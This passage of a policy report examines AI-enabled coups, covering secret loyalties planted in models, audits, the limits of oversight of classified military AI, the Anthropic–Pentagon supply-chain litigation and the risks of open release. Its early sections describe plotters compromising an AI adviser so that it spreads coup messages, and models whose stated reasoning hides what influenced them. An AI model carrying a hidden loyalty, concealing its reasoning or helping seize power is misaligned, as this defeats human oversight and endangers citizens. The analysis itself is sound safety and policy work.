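Nobody has publicly shown that a model in government use has a secret loyalty, and the loyalties in these experiments were crude compared with one that could lead a model to plan a coup. The results do show that auditors have a reasonable chance of detecting a secret loyalty if they can see the model's weights and training data, but very little chance if they can only ask it questions. Few people outside a secret programme would have access to the weights and training data.

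### Exclusive access to powerful AI

If everyone had equally good AI, a would-be dictator's opponents could use theirs to resist. Much of the danger comes from a few people having AI that nobody else can match. A government that keeps its best hacking and planning tools secret creates this situation almost automatically, because only a handful of cleared officials can use them. The government may have good reasons for the secrecy, such as keeping the tools away from terrorists.

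In another of the Forethought scenarios, officers throughout an army rely on the same AI adviser. A few officers with clearance to use the most advanced hacking AI break into the adviser and make it tell everyone that the army supports a coup and that the outcome is already certain. This message serves the same purpose as the radio announcement in Singh's account, but each commander receives it privately from a source they trust. The plotters need only a few units of their own to occupy government buildings.

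The agency could stop the plot when the officers start using the hacking AI. A second agency might have to approve each operation, with a record that the users can't alter. The army could also run the same AI on its own systems first and fix the flaws it found. Commanders would be safer still with a way to reach one another that did not depend on the adviser.

Officials with exclusive access might instead have AI design new weapons and build them in automated factories, perhaps under the cover of a research project. Forethought argues that this could be quick and secret because there would be no human workers to report it. But factories need land, electricity and materials, and budget officials or suppliers could notice them. Others would therefore have more chances to intervene than they would with a break-in carried out entirely on computers.

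### How a new ruler could keep power

Taking power is often easier than keeping it. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders overthrew 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed about a tenth. Dictators therefore have most to fear from the generals, ministers and security chiefs they depend on.

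AI could let a leader replace his allies one by one. Cheap surveillance would help him detect conspiracies early, and automated forces could arrest the conspirators without the help of a garrison that might be disloyal. His remaining allies would have less bargaining power, because he could threaten to automate their jobs too.

Ordinary people would lose bargaining power too. A strike like the one that defeated Kapp would do little damage if machines ran the power stations. Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also produces a podcast, that AI would mean a country no longer needed an "empowered and healthy" population to stay competitive. Forethought compares this to oil-rich states whose governments depend less on taxpayers and often become less accountable to them. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies could be in the same position.

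Dictators also die, and their regimes often weaken when they do. AI could keep pursuing a ruler's goals after his death, but each new model that replaced an old one would have to inherit the same loyalty. If the loyalty has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each replacement, it has about a 61 per cent chance of surviving 50 of them. The ruler could avoid that risk by keeping the old model, but his country would fall behind rivals that kept improving theirs.

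A new ruler would be most vulnerable between automating the army and automating the economy, because he would still need people to run hospitals, ports and factories. He would probably also need foreign equipment to make advanced chips, so other states could pressure him, although existing chips would keep running for years. An AI-enabled coup could therefore succeed without giving him a lasting advantage.

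### Why it might not work

Current AI is too unreliable for most of these plans. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson agreed that hiding a sophisticated loyalty in a present-day model would be very hard. Anyone who had kept a copy of the weights could discover the loyalty years later with better tests.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, argued that an executive who can create an AI that hides its loyalty should also worry that it is hiding its own goals from him. Davidson replied that the company might have much better tests than outside auditors, but he conceded that an executive who took this danger seriously would hesitate to spread the AI through the armed forces. An overconfident executive might go ahead anyway.

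Many governments keep several armed services and security agencies, partly so that each can resist the others. Erica De Bruin found in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) that such rival forces make coups less likely to succeed, although creating a new force can provoke an attempt. This protection is much weaker if all the services depend on one AI supplier, because a single compromised model could disable them all at once.

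Slow military adoption is a stronger objection, at least for the next few years. Maven helps officers choose targets, but it doesn't replace the soldiers who would have to surround a parliament. Davidson also pointed out that hundreds of specialised systems, rather than one general model, would control a future army's weapons. Contractors and military security staff would search these systems for foreign tampering, so a company executive who wanted the systems to be secretly loyal to him would have to hide that loyalty from all of these people.

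A war could speed up the adoption of robots, but a president may not need them to take power. Davidson's best historical example is Venezuela, where an elected government gradually took over the courts and legislature. AI could help a leader do this faster by drafting legal arguments, planning campaigns and finding offences to charge opponents with. Each step might look like normal politics, so there may be no single moment when soldiers or voters realise they should resist.

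Public resistance would matter most while the economy still depends on human workers. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was dissatisfied with its rule. Protesters can also win over soldiers sent to disperse them, but not drones. Davidson expects a cautious president to use drones to send protesters home without shooting, since he could lose support he still needs by killing people.

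### Davidson's estimate

Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up". He didn't say what period the estimate covered. He gives about the same probability to AI itself taking over.

He considers some of the conditions fairly likely. He expects very few companies to develop superintelligent AI, with little to restrain their chief executives or a government that wanted to control the technology. He also thinks company leaders will want to use AI to gain a bit more influence, and accuses Elon Musk of already doing this by changing the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok to promote his own political views.

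Two further steps seem less likely to him. Someone would have to decide to do something extreme, such as building in a secret loyalty, and the plan would then have to work. He suggested about 40 per cent for each:

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

He put this at roughly 10 per cent, then wondered whether it should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the president. If each route had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one coup would be 19 per cent.

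The calculation shows which steps matter to Davidson, but none of the numbers comes from data. Historical coup rates don't help much, because those coups needed human soldiers and most happened in much weaker democracies. Someone who thought each of the two steps had a 10 per cent chance would get 1 per cent by the same reasoning. The estimate is best read as one researcher's reason for taking the danger seriously.

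### What the proposed remedies leave uncovered

A determined leader could dismantle many of the proposed protections. Forethought still considers them worthwhile, because many people who would seize power if it were easy wouldn't spend years creating the opportunity.

One proposal is to train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. But a coup often begins with a dispute about what the law is. Parliament and the president may each accuse the other of acting illegally, and the president may already have filled the courts with supporters. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that the AI could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. That would help against corrupt judges, but someone would still have to train the AI on what counts as good faith.

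Requiring AI to obey the law also wouldn't stop a leader who gained power through legal steps, and it could prevent justified lawbreaking. Filan gave the example of the American colonies, whose break from Britain was illegal. The coup report tentatively proposes a simpler rule that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, and only human soldiers should deal with a rebellion at home. Testers could check that rule more easily, though it would not cover surveillance or arrests. Whoever holds a model's weights can also train it to ignore such rules.

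Audits could find secret loyalties in AI models, but they would not stop a president from openly demanding obedience. Auditors also have to repeat them whenever an agency retrains a model on a classified network. Developers can record a digital fingerprint of the weights after training, which would reveal later tampering but not a loyalty already present. If one company is far ahead, outside auditors may lack the knowledge to check its models, and the AI they use for the audit may come from that company.

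Using several suppliers would make it harder for one person to corrupt everything. If each of three suppliers has an independent 10 per cent chance of being secretly disloyal, the chance that all three are is 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one is rises to 27 per cent. Davidson thinks one could be enough for a coup, because a disloyal tenth of the military's AI could succeed if the rest did nothing. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if their systems actively check one another. He suggests that one company's AI could control a robot while another's could shut it down, so that a plotter would have to corrupt both.

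The Pentagon's eight agreements for classified networks look like a good start, although several of the companies mainly provide chips or computing services. The suppliers would also have to avoid depending on the same AI. If three weapons makers all use one company's AI to write their software, a secret loyalty in that AI could end up in the software of all three.

Combining American AI development into a single national project would remove most of this independence, and Forethought advises against it unless other dangers make it necessary. Davidson, though, thought when he spoke on AXRP that a very carefully designed national project could be safer than the present situation, in which company leaders face few checks. He thought several well-regulated projects would be safer still.

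Governments and developers could also share access to powerful AI so that no small group has a monopoly. Forethought recommends different rules for different abilities:

| Ability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Political strategy and planning | The public if possible, otherwise people from all parties, company staff and auditors |
| Hacking | Defenders of critical systems first, then more users |
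| AI research | Company staff and auditors |
| Weapons design | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |

Sharing access to AI is least useful for the most dangerous abilities, because wider access to hacking or weapons design also gives thieves and terrorists more opportunities. Access to the same model doesn't make people equally powerful either, since a president's office that can run a million copies has a huge advantage over a parliamentary committee that can run a hundred. If the army's robots obeyed the president, even a committee with a million copies could get only advice from its copies.

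## Who can check a classified AI programme

A legislative committee can't check a secret programme that nobody has told it about, even if it has excellent AI of its own. Even a full briefing may not be enough. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the law professor Ashley Deeks, a former White House national security lawyer, describes classified AI as one black box inside another. The outer box is the agency, whose work outsiders can't see, and the inner box is the model, because nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers.

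Suppose a model ranks a man as a likely bomb-maker and an officer orders a strike on him. An overseer with a security clearance could find out who approved the strike, but asking the model for its reasons might not help, because a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In 2025 Anthropic put hints about the right answers into test questions for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model. When the model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. The officer may not know the real reason for the ranking either. Deeks worries that officials will struggle to show that such decisions are lawful and competent.

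### Seven possible checks

| Check | What it can see | What it can stop | How secrecy limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative committees | Budgets, briefings and documents they demand | They can cut funding or change the law | Members can't tell voters what they learn |
| Inspectors general | An agency's files and staff | Nothing directly, since they only recommend | The defense secretary can block some inquiries |
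| Internal lawyers | Plans, before anyone carries them out | They can withhold approval | Leaders decide which lawyers get access |
| Courts | What the two sides submit | They can order a halt | Victims can't prove secret harm, and the government can withhold evidence |
| Suppliers | The model, before delivery | They can refuse to sell or update it | They can't see how an agency uses it |
| Whistleblowers | The part they work on | Nothing directly | They risk prison if they tell the public |
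| The press | Leaks and released records | Nothing directly | Agencies black out records, and sources fear prosecution |

In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect Americans' international calls and emails, and the records of many domestic ones, without court orders. The White House told a few congressional leaders about the programme, code-named Stellar Wind, but did not let them consult their staff. After a briefing in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice-president by hand that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme alone. A senator briefed on a classified AI model today would need even more technical help.

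Members of Congress can also ask questions in public, as Senator Elizabeth Warren's office did in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). But a single senator cannot compel an answer.

The NSA's inspector general did not learn about Stellar Wind until August 2002. Inspectors general also depend on the president to keep their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

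Lawyers inside the government had more effect. At first, one Justice Department lawyer wrote the opinions that justified Stellar Wind, and the White House refused to show them to the NSA's lawyers. In March 2004 new leaders at the department decided that part of the programme was illegal and would not approve it. Bush renewed the programme without their approval, then agreed to change it when they and the FBI director prepared to resign. A president can make such resistance less likely by choosing different lawyers. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers to act as roadblocks.

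The US military could have lawyers review every target even at the pace of the Iran war, about 340 targets a day. Spending half an hour on each would take 170 hours, or a working day for about 21 lawyers. But if the lawyers read only the file the software put together, they will probably miss the software's mistakes.

Most big phone companies cooperated with the NSA, but Qwest refused to hand over its customers' call records without a court order. The public learned of Stellar Wind only because officials talked to reporters. One official, the Justice Department lawyer Thomas Tamm, called the *New York Times* in 2004. The newspaper held the story for more than a year at the government's request and published it in December 2005, when the programme was over four years old. The FBI investigated Tamm for years, but prosecutors never charged him. In 2007 an appeals court dismissed a lawsuit against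 the programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had monitored them.

If AI did most of the analysts' work, fewer people could expose a similar programme. Nearly all the checks depend on someone inside telling someone outside. If the chance that useful information gets out is d, and each of n overseers who receives it has an independent chance c of recognising an abuse, the chance that at least one does is:

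d[1 − (1 − c)^n]

With seven overseers, a 20 per cent chance for each, and a 50 per cent chance that information gets out, the total is about 40 per cent. An eighth overseer adds about two points. Raising the chance that information gets out to 75 per cent adds about 20. These numbers are invented, but they show why a new oversight board may achieve little if the agency controls everything the board sees.

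### Anthropic's two limits

A supplier knows its model better than any other outsider, and in 2026 Anthropic tried to limit the Pentagon's use of Claude through its contract. The fullest public record is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 they had a special version, Claude Gov, which Anthropic allowed them to use for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not enforce either limit. It could not read what officials typed into Claude Gov, and it could not change the model or shut it down after delivery. A monitor gave each request a risk score, but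 Anthropic could not see the scores.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued in emails that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

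Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. On 9 March Anthropic challenged the designation under each statute in a different court.

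| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions it covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Lin suspended the designation | 8 April: the court left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Lin struck it down | 25 September: two judges upheld it and one dissented |

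Lin's March ruling also suspended Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. In April the D.C. Circuit was less willing to intervene during a war. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court thought the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of decisions about how the military obtained AI.

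### Why the two courts disagreed

Lin ruled in August that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond before imposing the penalties. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the undersecretary who was negotiating the contract. Under Pentagon rules, the undersecretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk. The memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. But the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

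By August the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might sabotage a future version. Lin found no evidence for this, and noted that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it. But she rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude.

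Her ruling also describes a failure of legislative oversight. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent the committees six identical letters that did not discuss any milder measures. The committees did not ask for more information.

In September the D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that they relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's reported objection that a military operation would break its terms of use.

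Lin had been much less worried by what appear to be the same incidents. The refusals came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation.

FASCSA covers the risk that someone might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that this includes manipulation without malice, so it did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from this reading. The majority also decided that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, whereas Lin had concluded that he acted because of what the company said in public. Both courts had much the same facts, so a higher court could disagree with either.

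Deeks argues that AI's opacity calls for closer oversight, but in the Anthropic case it gave judges a reason to defer to the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". She and Katsas suggested that its unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the supplier, could justify excluding it. But Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

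On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and the request was still pending two days later. Morse expects the court to grant it because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

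For now Lin's order still blocks the broader bans, but the Pentagon can use FASCSA to keep Claude out of its own contracts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the majority objected to how Anthropic trains Claude because the training could constrain military operations. That reasoning could also apply to a model trained to refuse illegal orders, one of the main proposed protections against an AI-enabled coup. A supplier that built such a model would risk losing its military business.

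### Who should set the limits

Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but Anthropic's executives are unelected, so a company like it that could veto lawful operations would have power over the armed forces without answering to the public. Another company could use such a veto to stop the United States from defending an ally. Thayer, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a system the armed forces depend on.

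Supplier limits also pose a practical danger. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit. An officer facing an incoming missile can't wait for a phone call. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's warning about the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail. If every supplier set its own limits, soldiers might also have to follow different rules for each program.

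Anthropic's defenders can reply that declining to sell something is different from controlling the buyer. The Pentagon had other suppliers and soon signed agreements with them. A developer also knows how its model fails, and a use can be legal and still be unsafe. Elections are a poor check on secret programmes, because voters can't punish a president for something they never hear about. The word "lawful" may also mean little if the executive interprets the law in secret, as it did with Stellar Wind.

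A contract limit is also a weak protection if the supplier cannot monitor compliance. Anthropic's terms might have deterred an official who worried about a later investigation, but the company would probably never have learned of a violation. Congress could settle more of the dispute by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Those limits would bind every supplier, and elected representatives would have set them.

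The two positions are easiest to reconcile on ordinary purchases, where the Pentagon can choose another product and Anthropic can keep its terms and lose the sale. They are harder to reconcile on whether the Pentagon can stop its other contractors from using Claude. The Pentagon argued that not buying from Anthropic wouldn't keep Claude out of products its contractors supply. Lin replied that Michael's memo never raised this concern and that ordinary procurement rules appeared able to deal with it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that under the majority's reasoning, the government might also exclude a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

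### What other suppliers accepted

In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Biddle found that all four contracts provide for the company and the military to exchange information. That could help a company learn about problems with its model, but it doesn't give the company a right to inspect classified uses.

| Supplier | Uses it allows | Known limits |
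|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All but two of the uses in dispute | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | All lawful uses | Conditions based largely on existing law and Pentagon policy, with some company staff involved |
| Google | All lawful uses | Not public in full; it reportedly removed some restrictions from its model |
| xAI | All lawful uses | Not public in full; it reportedly removed some restrictions from its model |

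By September 2026 the government had released only OpenAI's contract for classified networks, so outsiders could not properly compare its terms with those of other companies' contracts. OpenAI also denies agreeing to the request for "minimal refusal rates" that appears in the released version.

OpenAI has published parts of its agreement. It says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood at signing, so later changes to them could not loosen the limits. In March 2026 it added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a further agreement to use its services. These promises go beyond a term that only requires uses to be lawful. But to enforce them, OpenAI's staff would need enough access to notice a violation, and the company would have to be willing to risk penalties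 like those Anthropic received.

### Testing models for the government

Government experts can test a model without relying on its supplier's account of it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has tested commercial models since 2024 under voluntary agreements with developers. In October 2024, President Biden told the NSA to develop a way to test in secret how much models could help with hacking, and he gave the Energy Department a similar task for nuclear dangers.

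Secret testing has advantages. The NSA can compare a model's methods with its own classified ones and try the model on networks that civilian testers can't enter. If the agency finds a weakness, the developer may have to keep the fix secret, because describing a safeguard can help people get around it. But outsiders then can't judge whether the fix works or even exists.

The NSA has its own uses for these models. Lin's order cites news reports that the NSA began deploying Mythos in April 2026, and the agency later used AI to look for weaknesses in encryption. If the agency finds that a model is extremely good at hacking, it might advise the developer to restrict public access while the NSA continues to use the model. That advice could be sensible, but the agency would benefit from it even if it weren't.

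The White House has since brought intelligence officials closer to AI policy. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" that has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor hired by a developer might check the company's laboratories thoroughly without seeing how an intelligence agency uses the developer's models.

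On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. As director, Clayton oversees the country's intelligence agencies, including the NSA. If the force decides which models are safe to release, he will also be responsible for agencies that benefit from having better models than anyone else.

The United States has faced this conflict of interest before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics said for years that it put promotion first, and Congress split it up in 1974. In 2013 a panel appointed by President Obama recommended separating the part of the NSA that protects American networks from the part that spies on foreign ones. The NSA instead merged much of the two parts' work in 2016, partly because attackers and defenders need the same skills.

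An agency can reasonably test an AI ability that it also uses, because few others have the expertise. But it should not be the only body that sees the results or decides how to respond. A second group of cleared experts, answering to Congress or a civilian department, could repeat some of the tests and report any disagreement. This would cost little compared with the AI contracts, but the group would need access to the models, not just the agency's summary.

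### Rules on military AI

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which the department last rewrote in January 2023. It requires such weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and some types need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and it exempts cyber operations, so an AI that hacked a rival's power grid on its own would not be covered.

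OpenAI's 2026 contract relies on this directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress. A 2023 law does require the defence secretary to tell the defence committees about changes within 30 days. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in an urgent military situation, when commanders would most want to use an untested weapon.

Another Pentagon instruction, issued in December 2023, sets out how the armed forces should reduce harm to civilians, and Warren cited it in her July letter. The instruction does little without people to apply it, and the officials who described the Minab school strike said the department had cut its civilian protection teams.

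Biden's 2024 memorandum on national security AI came with a list of forbidden uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. In January 2025 Trump revoked the broader order on which the memorandum was based and told officials to review the policies that followed from it. A president can easily remove limits that a predecessor set by memorandum. Congress gave one principle a firmer basis in the defence act for 2025, which declares that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

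### The British "double lock"

Britain deals with part of the double black box by giving judges access to technical advice. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister who authorises an intelligence agency to intercept communications normally also needs the approval of a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge. Lawyers call this the "double lock". The commissioners' office inspects the agencies afterwards and has a panel of technology experts, so a judge who doesn't understand a new surveillance tool can ask someone other than the agency that wants to use it.

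A separate court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, hears complaints about secret surveillance. It can examine classified evidence that the complainant never sees. People can bring a case without first proving that an agency watched them, the requirement that ended the 2007 lawsuit over Stellar Wind. In February 2015 the tribunal ruled that GCHQ's rules for receiving data from the NSA had been unlawful until the government disclosed more about them in December 2014.

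The British system also has gaps. Warrants can cover bulk collections of data, and the commissioners depend on the agencies to describe accurately what their software does. The double lock applies to surveillance but not to warfare, so British forces don't need a judge's approval to use AI to choose targets abroad.

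## How secret use differs from open release and restricted access

In open release, a developer publishes a model's weights, while in restricted access it keeps them and lets only chosen users use the model or some of its abilities. The dangers of both differ from those of a secret programme, and a measure that reduces one kind of danger can increase another. The British double lock can work because the commissioners know which agencies they supervise, but it would be useless against a model that anyone can download.

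### The three arrangements compared

| | Secret use | Open release | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the ability | An armed force or intelligence agency, sometimes with its supplier | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power | The developer and the users it chooses |
| How many can misuse it | A few cleared people | Thousands or millions | Hundreds or thousands, plus the developer's staff |
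| Typical harm | Surprise attack, unchecked surveillance, seizure of power | Fraud, criminal hacking, help for terrorists | Misuse by a customer or insider; an unfair advantage for chosen users |
| Who notices | Insiders, and sometimes the victims | Victims and outside researchers | The developer, its testers and its customers |
| Whether anyone can withdraw it | Only the state that runs it | No | Yes, within hours |
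| Which remedy works best | Cleared overseers who don't answer to the agency | Tests before release, and stronger defences | Vetting, monitoring and fair rules for access |

Few people control a secret model, but they are already powerful. An intelligence agency has trained staff, legal powers and a large budget, and its government can combine the AI with weapons or police. Someone who downloads an open model may have little more than rented computers. A criminal with such a model could hold a hospital's records to ransom but couldn't order arrests. The worst harms from secret use therefore involve war or the seizure of power. Open release mostly adds to crime, although a very capable open model might help a few people cause mass death, for example with an engineered disease.

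With restricted access, the developer can vet users and usually see how they use the model, so it has a fair chance of catching misuse. But the developer decides who gets the benefits. A bank that can use the best model to find flaws in its software is safer than a competitor that can't. The developer's own staff may also have fewer restrictions than any customer.

The arrangements differ most in whether anyone can stop a model's use. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order restricting two of its models, and it cut off all their users that night. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes one of them, Fable 5, as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If Anthropic had published the weights, people could have kept running their own copies. A state can switch off its own secret model, but outsiders who don't know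 the model exists can't ask the state to do so.

### Many users or a few programmes

A simple calculation shows how much the number of users matters. All the figures in it are assumptions, because nobody has measured these probabilities. If each of n users has an independent chance p of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose that 10,000 people use an open model and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. If three secret programmes each have a 1 per cent chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster is about 3 per cent. On these figures, open release looks about twenty times as dangerous, even though each secret programme is a hundred times as likely as each user to cause a disaster.

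Under restricted access, the total risk depends on who counts as a user. If a developer admits 200 organisations and each poses a 1 in 10,000 risk, the total is only 2 per cent. But if 50 people in each organisation use the model and each person poses that same risk, there are 10,000 users and the total is 63 per cent. If vetting and monitoring lower each person's risk to one in a million, the total falls to 1 per cent.

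The ranking can change once the size of the disaster matters too. On average, the open model in this example causes one disaster (10,000 × 1/10,000) and the secret programmes cause 0.03 (3 × 0.01). Say that a disaster from which people recover within a year costs 10 units of harm. Multiplying the average number of disasters by the cost of each gives the expected harm:

| Assumption | Open release | Three secret programmes |
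|---|---|---|
| Every disaster costs 10 units | 10 | 0.3 |
| A secret programme's disaster costs 10 units a year for 50 years | 10 | 15 |
| The same, but defences also stop 95% of open misuse | 0.5 | 15 |
| Every disaster costs 500 units | 500 | 15 |

If a dictatorship would last 50 years, the secret programmes are worse than open release, even though they rarely lead to one. The break-even point in this example is about 33 years. Defences widen the difference, because hospitals and banks can prepare for attacks that use a model everyone can study, but nobody can prepare in the same way for a model they don't know about. In the last row, the open model can also do permanent damage, which makes open release far more dangerous again.

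In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish existential catastrophes, from which humanity could not recover, from recoverable ones that affect perhaps a tenth of humanity. They class a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential, along with human extinction. Because people can't learn from such mistakes afterward, some researchers give priority to rare but permanent disasters. Grey and Segerie add that others disagree about how much attention these deserve compared with harms that AI already causes.

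The formula also treats users as independent, which they aren't. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone publishes a method for turning the open model into a weapon. If that happens, each user's chance of causing a disaster becomes 1 in 1,000, and otherwise it is zero. Each user's average chance is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one disaster falls from 63 to 10 per cent. If the method is published, however, the expected number of disasters is about ten instead of one. Secret programmes aren't independent either, since a state that suspects its rival of having one is more likely to start its own.

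### Does openness spread power or arm attackers?

In 2015 Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, said the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". He reasoned that if everyone had it, no small group could use it to dominate the rest. This is also the main argument for open release as a protection against secret programmes, since exclusive access to powerful AI would make a coup easier.

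In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom accepts part of this argument. If developers publish their algorithms and code, the remaining differences between them come mainly from data and computing power. More developers will then be close to the frontier, and one is less likely to keep all the benefits for itself.

But it is also harder to be careful when developers are so close together. Bostrom imagines a developer that needs six more months to make a finished system safe. If it leads by a year, it can wait. If ten rivals are only a month behind, at least one of them may go ahead without the safety work. In a close race, a careful developer would also lose its lead if safety made its AI less effective, for example by making it run a hundred times more slowly.

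Bostrom also worries about technologies that make attack much easier than defence. If engineering a destructive microorganism became cheap while protection stayed expensive, each additional person able to release one would increase the chance that someone did. More AI systems wouldn't necessarily help, because systems built from the same published code may share the same faults.

Bostrom argues that openness might help a small group take power. In a closed field, a group has to make every discovery itself, which favours large organisations. In an open one, a small group may need only to add the last missing idea to what others have published. Suppose that one laboratory has 1,000 researchers and 100 small groups have ten each. If a group's chance of winning is proportional to its size, as it might be in an open field, the small groups together have a 50 per cent chance. If the chance rises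 with the square of the size, as it might in a closed field, they have only about 1 per cent. The argument applies if the missing piece is an idea. If it is computing power, governments and rich companies keep their advantage whether or not the code is public.

A developer could publish its work now and stop when AI becomes dangerous. Bostrom points out that this would undermine the purpose, because a promise to share has little value if the developer can break it when sharing matters most. He tentatively concludes that openness about code and science is mostly good in the short term, but that late in a race it would probably increase the risk of an irreversible disaster.

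Musk's argument is strongest for abilities that people can use to protect themselves, such as checking a government's claims or finding flaws in their own software. It is weak for abilities that can't be used for defence, such as designing a deadly virus, because people would not be safer from one another if everyone had the design.

### Marginal risk

Much of the recent debate is about marginal risk, which means the harm that a release adds to what people could already do:

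marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess the risk that an open model adds in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst describes a particular threat, how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, then asks how much the model would add to the threat and how easily defenders could cope with the addition. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. For example, a study might show that a model could explain how to make a poison, but not check whether a search engine could do the same. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency also compared open models with existing alternatives, and concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open models.

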